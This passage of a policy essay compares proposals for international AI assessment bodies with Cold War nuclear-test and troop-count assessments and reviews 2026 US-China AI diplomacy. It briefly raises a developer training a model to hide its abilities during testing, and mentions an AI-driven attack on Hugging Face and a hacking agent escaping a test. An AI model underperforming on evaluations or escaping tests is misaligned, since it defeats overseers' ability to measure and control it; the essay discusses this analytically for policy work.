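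Eight days later they developed the idea with five others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The proposal added that the panel should rely on commonly agreed measures of AI capability and help produce them where none existed. Amodei and Suleyman both ran AI companies at the time, so they were proposing a body to assess their own products. Beijing would probably also notice that all seven proposers were American or British.

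Mulgan and colleagues wanted their observatory to record incidents, collect statistics, and have working groups study the effects of AI on jobs, schools, hospitals and the media. An annual report would include predictions for systems likely to come into use within two or three years, and staff would quickly assess new developments between reports. The observatory would also offer governments model laws. This fits poorly with the proposal's stated focus on facts, and would give a government that disliked the laws a reason to distrust the data.

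Pouget and colleagues doubted that any one organisation could be fast, rigorous and politically acceptable at once, so they recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments as closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year, and the UN would formally request it for use in its own work.

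The proposals differ most over who writes the findings and how company secrets reach the writers.

| Proposal | Writers | Role of governments | Evidence from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Mainly scientists, including some working at the frontier | Members, kept at a distance from the experts | No special arrangement |
| Panel on AI Safety (Suleyman and colleagues) | Experts from companies, universities, government and civil society | No control over findings | Companies share details, and the panel protects their intellectual property |
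| UN report (Pouget and colleagues) | Scientists together with governments | Agree on the text | Would draw partly on the independent report |
| Independent report (Pouget and colleagues) | An international group of academics | At most, endorse the questions | Trusted intermediaries filter and pass on data |
| Global AI Observatory (Mulgan and colleagues) | Nominated experts, with contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens | Members, alongside universities and scientific bodies | A register of important systems, rules on access, and whistleblowers |

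Half of the two-report plan now seems to exist, since the Safety Report resembles the independent report. But the UN panel is closer to the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues thought would suit AI less well. The General Assembly appoints that committee's scientists, and governments comment on drafts without approving them. Pouget and colleagues argued that this works for radiation partly because the science is fairly settled and the committee does not address economic benefits. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes the negotiations that Costa Rica and Spain led over the UN panel as arduous. They produced a second report by scientists but still no process in which governments have to agree on a text.

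The independent report also lacks the permanent international home that Pouget and colleagues wanted. They rated three possible hosts, and none was strong on both technical competence and global inclusion. The OECD did best on competence, but they thought China was unlikely to be able to join its work as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which links scientific bodies around the world, did best on inclusion but has less secure funding. The network of AI safety institutes had promising staff but few members. Britain still runs the secretariat in the meantime. This may not stop the report from being widely used, since Britain also commissioned the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, and the UN used it widely without any formal link. But rival states may suspect one another of hiding AI progress, a problem that did not arise among readers of the Stern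 Review.

### What fixed scales can and cannot show

The OECD has already produced a trial version of one proposed function of an observatory. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, with the top level representing full human equivalence. The OECD placed AI systems at the time between levels 2 and 3 across the scales.

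An advantage of OECD scales over ordinary tests is that the top of the scale stays fixed, whereas a benchmark stops measuring progress once models answer nearly every question. Each level also has a written description. Two officials who disagree about whether a rival is close to "AGI" may mean different things by the term, but if they are discussing "level 4 in problem solving", they can at least consult the same description.

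The scales are much too coarse to measure the gap between the United States and China. If AI takes five years to rise one level, a country eight months behind is less than a seventh of a level behind, and both countries would get the same rating in most years. The published ratings don't compare the two countries anyway, because they describe AI in general rather than each country's best systems.

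They also measure reliability, but a worried government may care more about what a system can do occasionally. A system reaches a level only if it performs tasks "accurately and consistently". Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated network attack once in ten attempts. That isn't consistent, but a real attacker can try ten times.

The OECD built its AI indicators to help governments think about work and education, so they include no scale for hacking or weapons design. It has since used them in an exposure measure that compares what AI can do with what different occupations require. The same method could be applied to the job of AI researcher. If AI systems were coming close to doing that job unaided, a rival would have good reason to expect faster progress.

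Even the OECD's indicators took more than 50 experts five years to develop, and the trial version came out before the OECD had settled on a system for updating them. The OECD also admits that good tests for the higher levels are often missing. Those are the levels that frighten people, so an assessor would have to rely on judgement where two governments are most likely to disagree.

### Where the comparison with climate is weakest

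AI assessors depend on AI companies for much of the information they most need, whereas climate scientists can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission. Suleyman hoped that a respected panel would create an expectation that companies report to it, even before any law required them to, and that it could otherwise compile what was public. The world already has two such syntheses of public information. The expectation has had some effect, since 18 companies reviewed the latest Safety Report, but reviewing a draft involves much less disclosure than handing over test results on unreleased models.

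Confidential evidence would also weaken one of the IPCC's main strengths, which is that anyone who doubts a finding can look up the papers behind it and read the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Readers could not check company data this way if it reached the writers only through the trusted intermediaries that Pouget and colleagues suggest.

AI also moves too fast for the IPCC's timetable. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, the rate given in the Safety Report, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. A horizon of two hours when work began on an assessment would reach roughly 760 hours, or 19 working weeks, by the time governments approved the summary.

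The proposers anticipated this problem and proposed publishing more often. Mulgan and colleagues said from the start that an observatory would have to work far faster than the IPCC, and the Safety Report's Key Updates and the UN panel's thematic briefs are based on the same reasoning. Frequent updates help with speed, but governments that needed a week to choose among findings from existing reports can't approve a new text every three months, so faster reports will nearly always be published without government approval.

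The third difference, and the hardest to get around, is that the capability of a country's AI systems is a form of power, so its government may want to hide or inflate it, as Fearon's argument about private information predicts. Telling the IPCC how much coal it burns does not make a country easier to attack, and exaggerating the amount gives it no military advantage.

Climate delegates fight hardest when a text sorts countries into groups. Hughes describes a long struggle over how to divide developed from developing countries, which peaked during the IPCC's fifth assessment, because the labels affect who has to cut emissions. An assessment meant to correct American and Chinese beliefs about each other would have to compare the two countries on almost every page. Drafters might write that the best Chinese models trail by about eight months. After line-by-line approval, that could easily become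 a statement that the gap between leading developers varies with the measure used, which is true but too vague to change anyone's estimate.

AI also lacks a long-established science. Ho and colleagues warn that if member states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there will be no discipline as robust as climate science to help those experts resist political pressure.

Separating the scientific report from the political one keeps diplomats from altering the figures, but it also means that no government has signed the report containing them. Pouget and colleagues would connect the two reports through a formal agreement and shared staff, which would give the scientists' work some UN standing. That may be enough for a government learning about AI risk. But a government that wants to know whether its rival accepts a particular comparison would still have to wait several years for the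 approved text, which might not include the comparison.

Governments might do better to approve the method but not the results. American and Chinese experts could agree on a set of tests, the prompts and software to use, and a rule for converting scores into a lag in months. Scientists could then publish new results every few weeks without further approval. Suleyman and colleagues came close to this when they asked for commonly agreed measures, and the IPCC already has governments settle a report's outline before its findings are known. A government that has accepted a test in advance can still reject an unwelcome score, but it will appear to be objecting to the score rather than the test. The method would work best on models that both countries can obtain, because an agreement on how to measure the lag would not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to provide access to their other models.

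## Have hostile states ever accepted a common technical assessment?

Governments that distrusted each other accepted a common technical assessment at least three times during the Cold War, always about nuclear testing. Soviet and American scientists agreed in 1958 on how to detect tests, though the agreement began to break down within five months. A UN committee that included both countries reported on the dangers of fallout. Another group, founded in 1976, designed the system now used to detect secret nuclear explosions. Other attempts failed, such as when NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact argued for years about how many soldiers the Pact had. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq although international inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

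### Detecting nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

In the late 1950s both superpowers were considering a ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted a reliable way to catch cheating before signing, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Underground tests were the hardest to police because their tremors look much like those from earthquakes. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out whether detection was feasible. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed a month later.

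Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that July. They had plenty of data on explosions in the air, but Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that they had seismic records of only one underground nuclear explosion. The American test, named Rainier, took place in 1957 and had the force of 1,700 tons of TNT, or 1.7 kilotons.

The experts settled the number of stations partly by calculation and partly by bargaining. The Western side estimated that catching one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, and the Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land, and both sides accepted it. This network would correctly identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 suspicious events a year for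 inspectors to visit.

The Soviet delegates gave way on several points that mattered to their government. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account in the CIA's files, Scoville describes how they accepted foreign observers on air-sampling flights over Soviet territory, 15 to 20 foreign-staffed control posts, and the principle of inspection. Many of the American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. All the Western representatives Scoville discussed this with had changed their minds by the end, partly because the Soviet side kept pressing for a more sensitive network than the West had asked for. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union would rather abandon a ban openly than risk being caught violating it. The conference had a purely technical agenda, but it also changed beliefs about a rival's intentions. A written report on AI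 capabilities would be less likely to do that.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year. Both countries stopped testing after a final round of tests, but the Soviet Union openly resumed in 1961, much as Scoville had predicted.

By then the scientific agreement had broken down. Hardtack II, a new series of American underground tests in October 1958, produced more seismic data. In January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size might be 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its tremor by a factor of up to 300. An American panel soon judged a factor of ten more realistic, but the theory had already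 given opponents of a test ban a strong argument.

Scientists from both sides met again in November 1959. They had readings from the same explosions, yet they split entirely along national lines. The Soviet experts left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where they considered the signals unreliable, and the Americans kept them. The two sides then fitted different formulas relating an explosion's seismic magnitude, M, to its force in kilotons, Y:

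- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, where log Y is zero, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as such an explosion, while the Soviet experts expected 3,000. The formulas agree only at about 45 kilotons. The two sides therefore disagreed most about small explosions, which a cheating state could hide most easily.

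Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. On the American side, Hans Bethe supported a ban but still defended Latter's theory, even though it made a ban harder to achieve. The data were thin enough that scientists on both sides could honestly reach the conclusions that suited their governments.

Later tests showed that the Americans had been much too pessimistic. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) gives a formula from 1981 that puts a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better, a similar formula gives 4.45, which is above both. In 1959 an American government seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible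 to tell from five-kiloton explosions, but the true number was about zero.

The correction came too late. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the network planned in Geneva.

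### Measuring fallout, 1955 to 1963

The dispute over fallout became serious in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one man died. Some scientists warned of cancers and genetic damage around the world, while supporters of testing thought the danger trivial. In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, published an account of fallout that critics attacked as a biased defence of testing.

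The UN General Assembly set up its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation that December. Both superpowers were members, but states argued over who else should join. India and the Soviet Union wanted to include more neutral and communist states, among them mainland China, according to an encyclopedia entry on Surf Wiki. The committee had no power to make recommendations about nuclear tests.

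Members of the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation pooled measurements of radioactive material in air, soil, food and human bone. No government could control this evidence, because fallout from a test in Nevada or on the Soviet Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya came down in other countries too. The committee adopted its first report unanimously in June 1958, and a second followed in 1962, as the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006) recounts. Nobody knew whether very small doses caused harm, so the first report set out what would follow in either case. The committee rejected Soviet wording that called for an immediate end to tests, and instead said that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health.

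Neither superpower stopped testing because of the first report. In October 1961 the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons, and the United States resumed atmospheric testing the following year. The 1963 treaty ended atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and its preamble mentions contamination of the environment. The committee's work probably made fallout harder for governments to dismiss, but Barth gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which frightened both sides into serious negotiations. They also gave up little by moving their tests underground, since they could keep developing weapons there.

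### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

A ban on all nuclear tests still depended on whether a worldwide network could detect underground explosions. In July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study this. Over the next 20 years more than 50 countries took part, and every report and procedure needed unanimous agreement. A United Nations progress report lists Chinese, Soviet and American experts among those who presented national research to the group.

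By 1978 the group had designed a network of more than 50 stations that would send data to international centres. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, explains that the group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every tremor, with details such as its time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. The book is an insider's history, since Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout.

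The group then tested the system. Dahlman, who chaired the group, writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* (2013) that in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent summaries, mostly of earthquakes, to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The second trial, in 1991, added full recordings and a centre in Canberra. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that reconciling the four centres' results proved so difficult that the group decided to use only one centre.

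The third trial began full operation in 1995, and over the next five years its single centre catalogued 99,212 events. In 1996 two teams there analysed the same data independently, and their lists of events differed mainly over the weakest signals. In 1959 the delegations had disagreed even about the magnitude of a test of around 20 kilotons, which the Americans put at 4.8 and the Soviet side at 5.1.

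The group's design became the basis of the monitoring system in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's data centre publishes measurements and screens out events that look natural, but it leaves member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test that broke the treaty. A government could therefore accept the centre's data without letting foreign officials judge its conduct, which probably made the system easier to join.

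The science was ready long before governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994, after the Cold War had ended. North and Stead write that political change removed old objections to sending continuous live seismic recordings abroad. Dahlman stresses that nobody had treated the work of the Group of Scientific Experts as a commitment to negotiate, which may be why it survived the tense years of the early 1980s. The treaty has still not entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its monitoring network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

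### Counting troops, 1973 to 1989

NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna in October 1973 on cutting their forces in central Europe. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to a common ceiling of 900,000 soldiers and air force personnel, so the size of each side's cuts depended on how many it had. The alliances did no joint count, and each declared its own numbers and used its intelligence services to estimate the other's.

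In 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared 815,000 ground troops and 182,000 air force personnel, according to the encyclopedia article *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*. On those figures, it would have had to cut 97,000 personnel to reach the ceiling, about as many as the 90,000 to 100,000 NATO would have cut. On Western figures, the Pact would have had to cut about 240,000, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*. To accept NATO's count, the Pact would have had to give up a large advantage and admit that it had understated its forces.

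NATO's numbers also depended on assumptions that the Pact had some reason to question. In a memorandum, the CIA (1974) and its military counterpart raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500, mainly because they now believed that nearly every division had received extra tanks, not just some as they had earlier assumed. The allies disagreed about troops as well. Under a draft instruction in the CIA archive, American delegates were to record a formal reservation if a NATO conference voted for totals much higher than those it had already agreed.

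The two alliances never agreed on the numbers. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes their diplomats still meeting every week in Vienna after seven years, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. Working from Warsaw Pact archives, Bluth found that the Eastern side had tried to preserve its advantages. He also found that Soviet military leaders in the 1980s saw the balance shifting towards the West, so the side NATO feared was itself becoming more anxious.

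Progress came after Moscow changed its policy in December 1988, when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced large military cuts without waiting for NATO to match them. The next month the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its forces for the first time, though it still claimed "rough parity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. An American official quoted in the same newspaper's *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* nevertheless called the figures "in the right ballpark". New talks opened in March 1989 and produced a treaty in 1990 that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, which inspectors could count more easily than soldiers.

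### Inspecting Iraq, 2002 to 2003

The inspectors in Iraq had far better access than the assessors in any of the Cold War cases. The United States believed that Iraq had restarted the nuclear weapons programme that inspectors had dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq denied this. Most American intelligence agencies endorsed the US view in October 2002, though the State Department's analysts dissented.

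The UN Security Council sent inspectors back that November. A UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. The inspectors could visit sites without warning, take samples, read documents and question scientists.

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. They had also checked specific American claims and concluded that aluminium tubes Washington thought were for enriching uranium were more likely for rockets, and that documents about an attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. Blix said his remaining work would take months.

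The two governments did not agree on anything as a result. Iraq had admitted the inspectors and was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but under threat of attack. France, Germany and Russia pointed to the findings when they opposed the war. Vice President Dick Cheney said on American television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began four days later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

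Washington had some reason for its distrust. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from the IAEA, and inspectors can never search everywhere. But the Bush administration had also moved well over 100,000 troops to the region before ElBaradei reported, and each month of further inspections would have made the deployment harder to sustain.

### Why some assessments worked better than others

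| Case | Evidence | Could both sides measure it independently? | How new findings could enter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts | Shared readings, without agreed rules for analysing them | Yes | No agreed procedure | Agreement, then a split |
| UN radiation committee | Pooled national measurements | Yes | Further reports | Agreed reports, uncertain effect on policy |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Shared network and procedures | Yes | Repeated trials | Basis of a treaty's monitoring system |
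| Vienna talks | Rival declarations and intelligence | Only in part | No joint procedure | No agreed count |
| Iraq inspections | Access to sites, documents and people | Only with Iraq's permission | Regular reports to the Security Council | Invasion |

All three Cold War agreements concerned a physical signal that crossed borders, such as seismic waves from a Soviet explosion or fallout from an American one. The country responsible could not stop others from detecting it. Soldiers in barracks and centrifuges in a basement gave off no comparable signal, so the other side had to rely on declarations, spies or inspections that the host country permitted.

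In 1959, a shared signal was not enough to produce agreement. The delegations chose their rules after seeing the readings, when each could tell which rule would help its government. The later group had more data, but it also had common procedures and years of practice on earthquakes, which were politically neutral. Its scientists could find out why their results differed while no one was making accusations.

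The Geneva report of 1958 also lacked an agreed way to incorporate new evidence. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, treated the report as binding. His colleagues rejected the new American data partly because the seismographs used did not match those in the report, although the chief American scientist said no existing instrument did. The Group of Scientific Experts avoided this problem by expecting to revise its design after each trial.

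The hardest condition to judge is whether a government wants to be persuaded, because it is easy to conclude afterwards that any government that rejected a finding never wanted to be. Two cases do offer some evidence from the time. Eisenhower asked for the Geneva conference and acted on its report within a day. In 2003 the Bush administration was already preparing for war when the inspectors reported. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition mattered, and the end of the Cold War also helped both the test-ban treaty and the treaty on conventional forces.

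### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

American and Chinese experts could meet the condition of shared instruments for any model that both can download. They could practise by separately running the same tests on older open-weight models and comparing results, much as the seismologists practised on earthquakes. This would reveal few secrets and show where their methods differ before they compared the models that worry their governments. They could also copy the two levels of data by exchanging scores routinely and full test records only on request. CAISI has already reproduced some of the scores that Chinese companies reported, so the technical obstacles look manageable.

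They would also need to agree on the rules before seeing the results. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far behind V4 was largely because they counted different tests, much as the delegations of 1959 counted different seismic stations. Replacing American and Chinese officials with honest scientists would not alone settle such a dispute.

No physical signal reveals an unreleased model. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its electricity use helps indicate its computing power, but estimating capability from computing power is even less certain than estimating an explosion's yield from a tremor. In 1960 both superpowers provisionally accepted a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. That magnitude was later found to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet site. AI adds another source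 of error because methods keep improving. On the Safety Report's figures, a country whose methods were a year ahead could get as much from its computers as a rival with two to six times as many.

A developer might train a model to hide its abilities during testing, which could cause the same trouble for AI assessments that Latter's cavity caused for the test ban. A sceptical official would only have to show that this was possible, not that a rival had done it. Testers would need to estimate how much ability a developer could plausibly hide, as the American panel did for cavities when it replaced Latter's factor of 300 with ten.

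Room to revise is the easiest condition to meet, because the Safety Report and the UN panel already publish regular updates. But AI assessments have to be revised much faster than seismic ones. The rock under Nevada carries waves the same way it did in 1959, so a better formula stays useful for decades, while a measured gap between American and Chinese models may be out of date within months. Governments would have to accept in advance that new tests will replace old ones. Otherwise, the side that liked the previous result could defend it as Fedorov defended the 1958 report.

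Scientists cannot make a government willing to accept a technical assessment, but they can prepare for when it is. The Group of Scientific Experts spent 18 years on its system before treaty negotiations began. The inspectors in Iraq had less than four months, and they started when one government was already preparing to attack. Scientists working on AI assessments are unlikely to have 18 years, which is a reason to begin joint trials on open-weight models while relations are still poor.

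## Would Washington and Beijing accept a common assessment of AI?

Washington has refused to endorse either international report, although American scientists help write both. Beijing has supported both, but it has not yet had to accept an unwelcome finding about China. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk directly about AI. By late November they had promised a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but not a shared account of what each side's systems can do.

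### Washington's refusals

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. American officials also commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed. The department did not respond when a journalist asked why. It may have disliked the findings, or the administration may have wanted fewer international commitments, since it had pulled out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Officials can still learn from a draft they refuse to sign, so the missing signature doesn't prove that nobody in Washington used the findings.

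The United States has publicly opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly considered the 40 scientists whom the Secretary-General had proposed for the panel, and the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

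The delegate, Lauren Lovelace, cited American sovereignty and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. She objected to the panel's authority, not the quality of its science. Her objection to the panel "as currently constituted" might leave room for a different arrangement, but a government that considers AI outside the UN's competence is unlikely to be satisfied by new members.

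The United States did not boycott the UN's expert bodies altogether. At the same meeting, the assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects the UN's operations. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, also sit on the AI panel (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, 2026). When governments met in Geneva in July to discuss the panel's first report, the United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation "at the working level".

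Washington needs a public report less than most governments do. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, as Tanner and colleagues explain. CAISI also has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. American officials can learn about these models before any panel could publish its findings, and they can download most Chinese models. Evidence about unreleased Chinese systems would help them most, but neither report contains any.

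Even so, well-informed officials make claims that a common assessment could correct. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with China, told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. It was already public knowledge that the attack on Hugging Face four months earlier had come from OpenAI's models, and the UN panel had since reported publicly to the General Assembly on loss of control.

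President Trump restated the American position at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, telling the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The next day, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These positions are compatible if Trump mainly objects to international bodies writing rules for American companies. In that case, he might accept an assessment that he and Xi arranged themselves, but not a UN report.

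### What has China accepted?

China's support for the two reports has been steadier and has required little of it. It has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, and it voted for the UN panel along with most of the world. Two Chinese scientists are on the UN panel: Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business and now directs a research laboratory, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute.

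At the General Assembly, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own expertise, as a "core issue". Most governments want the same. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. But a panel that concentrates on helping poorer countries use AI has less time to compare the United States and China, and it could do everything China asked without correcting any belief the two countries hold about each other.

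Beijing is also building an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and by July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. At that month's conference in the city, Xi said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than "a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing countries. The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. An assessment based in either group would look partisan to the other government, however good its science was.

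One Chinese proposal comes closer to a common assessment. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative that invites organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. If American institutes joined, it could give testers in both countries something practical to agree on. But the American institutes may well hesitate because a Chinese state body started it, much as Chinese officials might hesitate over a report with a secretariat staffed by the British government.

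Chinese experts and newspapers cite the international reports readily, but selectively. China Daily highlighted the Safety Report's favourable mention of China's national framework for AI safety and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing cites the same report on cyberattacks and biological weapons. She also warns of misperception, since a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She uses the report as evidence of shared risks, not to judge how far ahead American companies are.

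The longest Chinese commentary on the UN panel's report is Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The Fudan scholars praise the panel for moving the debate from "a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence". They repeat the panel's figure for the American share of the world's largest computing clusters but omit its figure for the Chinese share. They treat the American share as a problem of concentration that makes poorer countries depend on a few suppliers. They also note that the panel recognised the contribution of Chinese open models.

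Their criticisms are mild. They note that the panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American foundation, and they want poorer countries to help set the agenda. They also want further study of export controls on chips and of international ways to verify what happened after an AI agent causes damage. American officials who consider the panel an overreach would probably see a UN study of their export controls as proof that they are right.

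China's willingness to rely on a common assessment is therefore largely untested. A harder test would be a finding that open-weight models had become too dangerous to release. Almost all of China's models are open, and its companies use them to win customers at home and abroad. The American policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander predict in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. A scientific panel could raise that suspicion even without recommending a restriction, because readers could infer one from its findings.

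### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official U.S.-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the two governments wanted to discuss different things. White House and State Department officials led an American delegation of technical experts. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* is more sympathetic to the Chinese side, which seems to have seen the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks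 had done.

The governments never held a second round of talks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the channel lapsed when the administration changed in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

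Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview helped restart US-China talks on AI. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman spoke of developing and governing AI for the good of humanity, but did not mention non-state groups or a protocol.

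Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the two sides had still not settled the place, date, agenda or delegations, though China now wanted technical talks instead of political ones. They discussed AI in September, during trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", wording too general to distinguish them from most other diplomatic meetings.

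Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the clearest commitments so far, but the two governments described them differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents". Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

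The difference in names is harmless as long as "super intelligence" is just Trump's word for AI. But most specialists reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet. If a future American administration returned to that meaning, a channel for "SI incidents", unlike one for "AI incidents", might no longer cover an ordinary hacking agent that had escaped from a test. Neither government has publicly explained which incidents count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

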